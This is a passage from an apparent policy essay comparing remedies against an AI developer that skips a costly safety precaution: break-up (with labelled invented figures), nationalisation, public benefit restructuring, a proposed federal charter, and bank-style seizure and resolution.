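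The total for all three is $7.5 million, compared with $22.5 million for the original developer. Liability deters only a third as much because an outbreak puts only a third of the assets at risk.

The cost of the precaution may not shrink with the company. If each of the three companies has to spend the full $500 million, together they spend $1.5 billion a year to prevent $1.5 billion of expected harm, and only break even. The European Union's maximum fine for each company would fall from $600 million to $200 million. If the court copied the Standard Oil breakup and created 34 companies, each would have about $590 million in revenue, barely enough to be liable for fines under SB 53.

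The regulator could reduce these problems by making the new companies share the cost of the precaution and guarantee each other's liabilities. It would then have to stop this safety arrangement from becoming a cartel. With the figures in the invented case, a break-up does not make the outbreak less likely, and it gives the owners less reason to prevent it. A legislator might still favour a break-up to limit a company's economic or political power.

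### Public ownership and federal charters

Schneier and Sanders (2026) propose public ownership in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They argue that people who distrusted corporate AI founded both companies, and that market incentives then led the companies to protect investor value. Anthropic's November listing suggests that the markets have not rejected the company so far.

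The US Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. In the invented case, the state would have to pay about $300 billion. Borrowing that at 3% (an invented rate) would cost $9 billion a year in interest, or 18 times the cost of the precaution. The company's profits would cover some of this, but ordering the company to take the precaution would be much cheaper. Buying the company at full price would not deter anyone either, because the shareholders would lose nothing. After a disaster the company would be worth far less, and the state could take control cheaply in return for compensating victims, as Japan did with TEPCO.

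A state that owned the developer might ignore danger for the sake of revenue or military advantage, and its regulators would be policing their own government. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms' *The danger of government-controlled Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also warns that proposals to nationalise or regulate AI could bring people's private conversations under state surveillance. It responds to calls for such measures in Canada after a mass shooter's conversations with ChatGPT came to light.

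*Reconstituting Corporate Power & Accountability*, an article in the Texas Law Review, proposes that states prosecute companies that commit crimes and restructure them as public benefit corporations, which stay private but pursue a stated public good as well as profit. But OpenAI and Anthropic are already public benefit corporations. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compared the structures of leading AI companies and concluded that they all "ultimately move to the beat of the market". To change a developer's behaviour, a court would have to replace the people who control the company or order specific precautions.

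Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework for a National AI Charter Act would give the federal government the power to close AI companies. In The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), Jayapal says that every AI company would need a federal charter. The charter's terms would include a ban on models that could escape human control or help build weapons of mass destruction, and companies that broke the terms would "get shut down". The government would no longer depend on Delaware to act or have to prove that a company had abused its corporate powers.

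The framework would also separate AI companies from the large technology groups. That could leave victims with less to collect, because a developer split off from Alphabet could no longer draw on Alphabet's cash and income. A charter law could require the separated company to hold more insurance or capital to make up for this.

A single federal regulator might be too close to the industry, or might use the charter to punish the government's critics. Teachout warns in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that companies can capture a regulator, and calls for enforcement by state attorneys general and private lawsuits as well. A charter law could preserve both kinds of enforcement and let a company appeal to a court before it closes.

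Jayapal models the framework partly on national bank charters. The way the United States closes failed banks would suit AI developers better than an ordinary dissolution. When First Republic Bank failed in 2023, the authorities seized it and sold most of it to JPMorgan Chase the same day. Its branches opened as usual, but its shareholders lost almost everything. An AI regulator with similar powers could remove a developer's owners and managers, guard the weights, and let hospitals and other customers keep using the model once the precaution was in place. The regulator would need engineers ready to take over, and each developer would need to write a plan in advance for running or shutting down its models without the people who built them.
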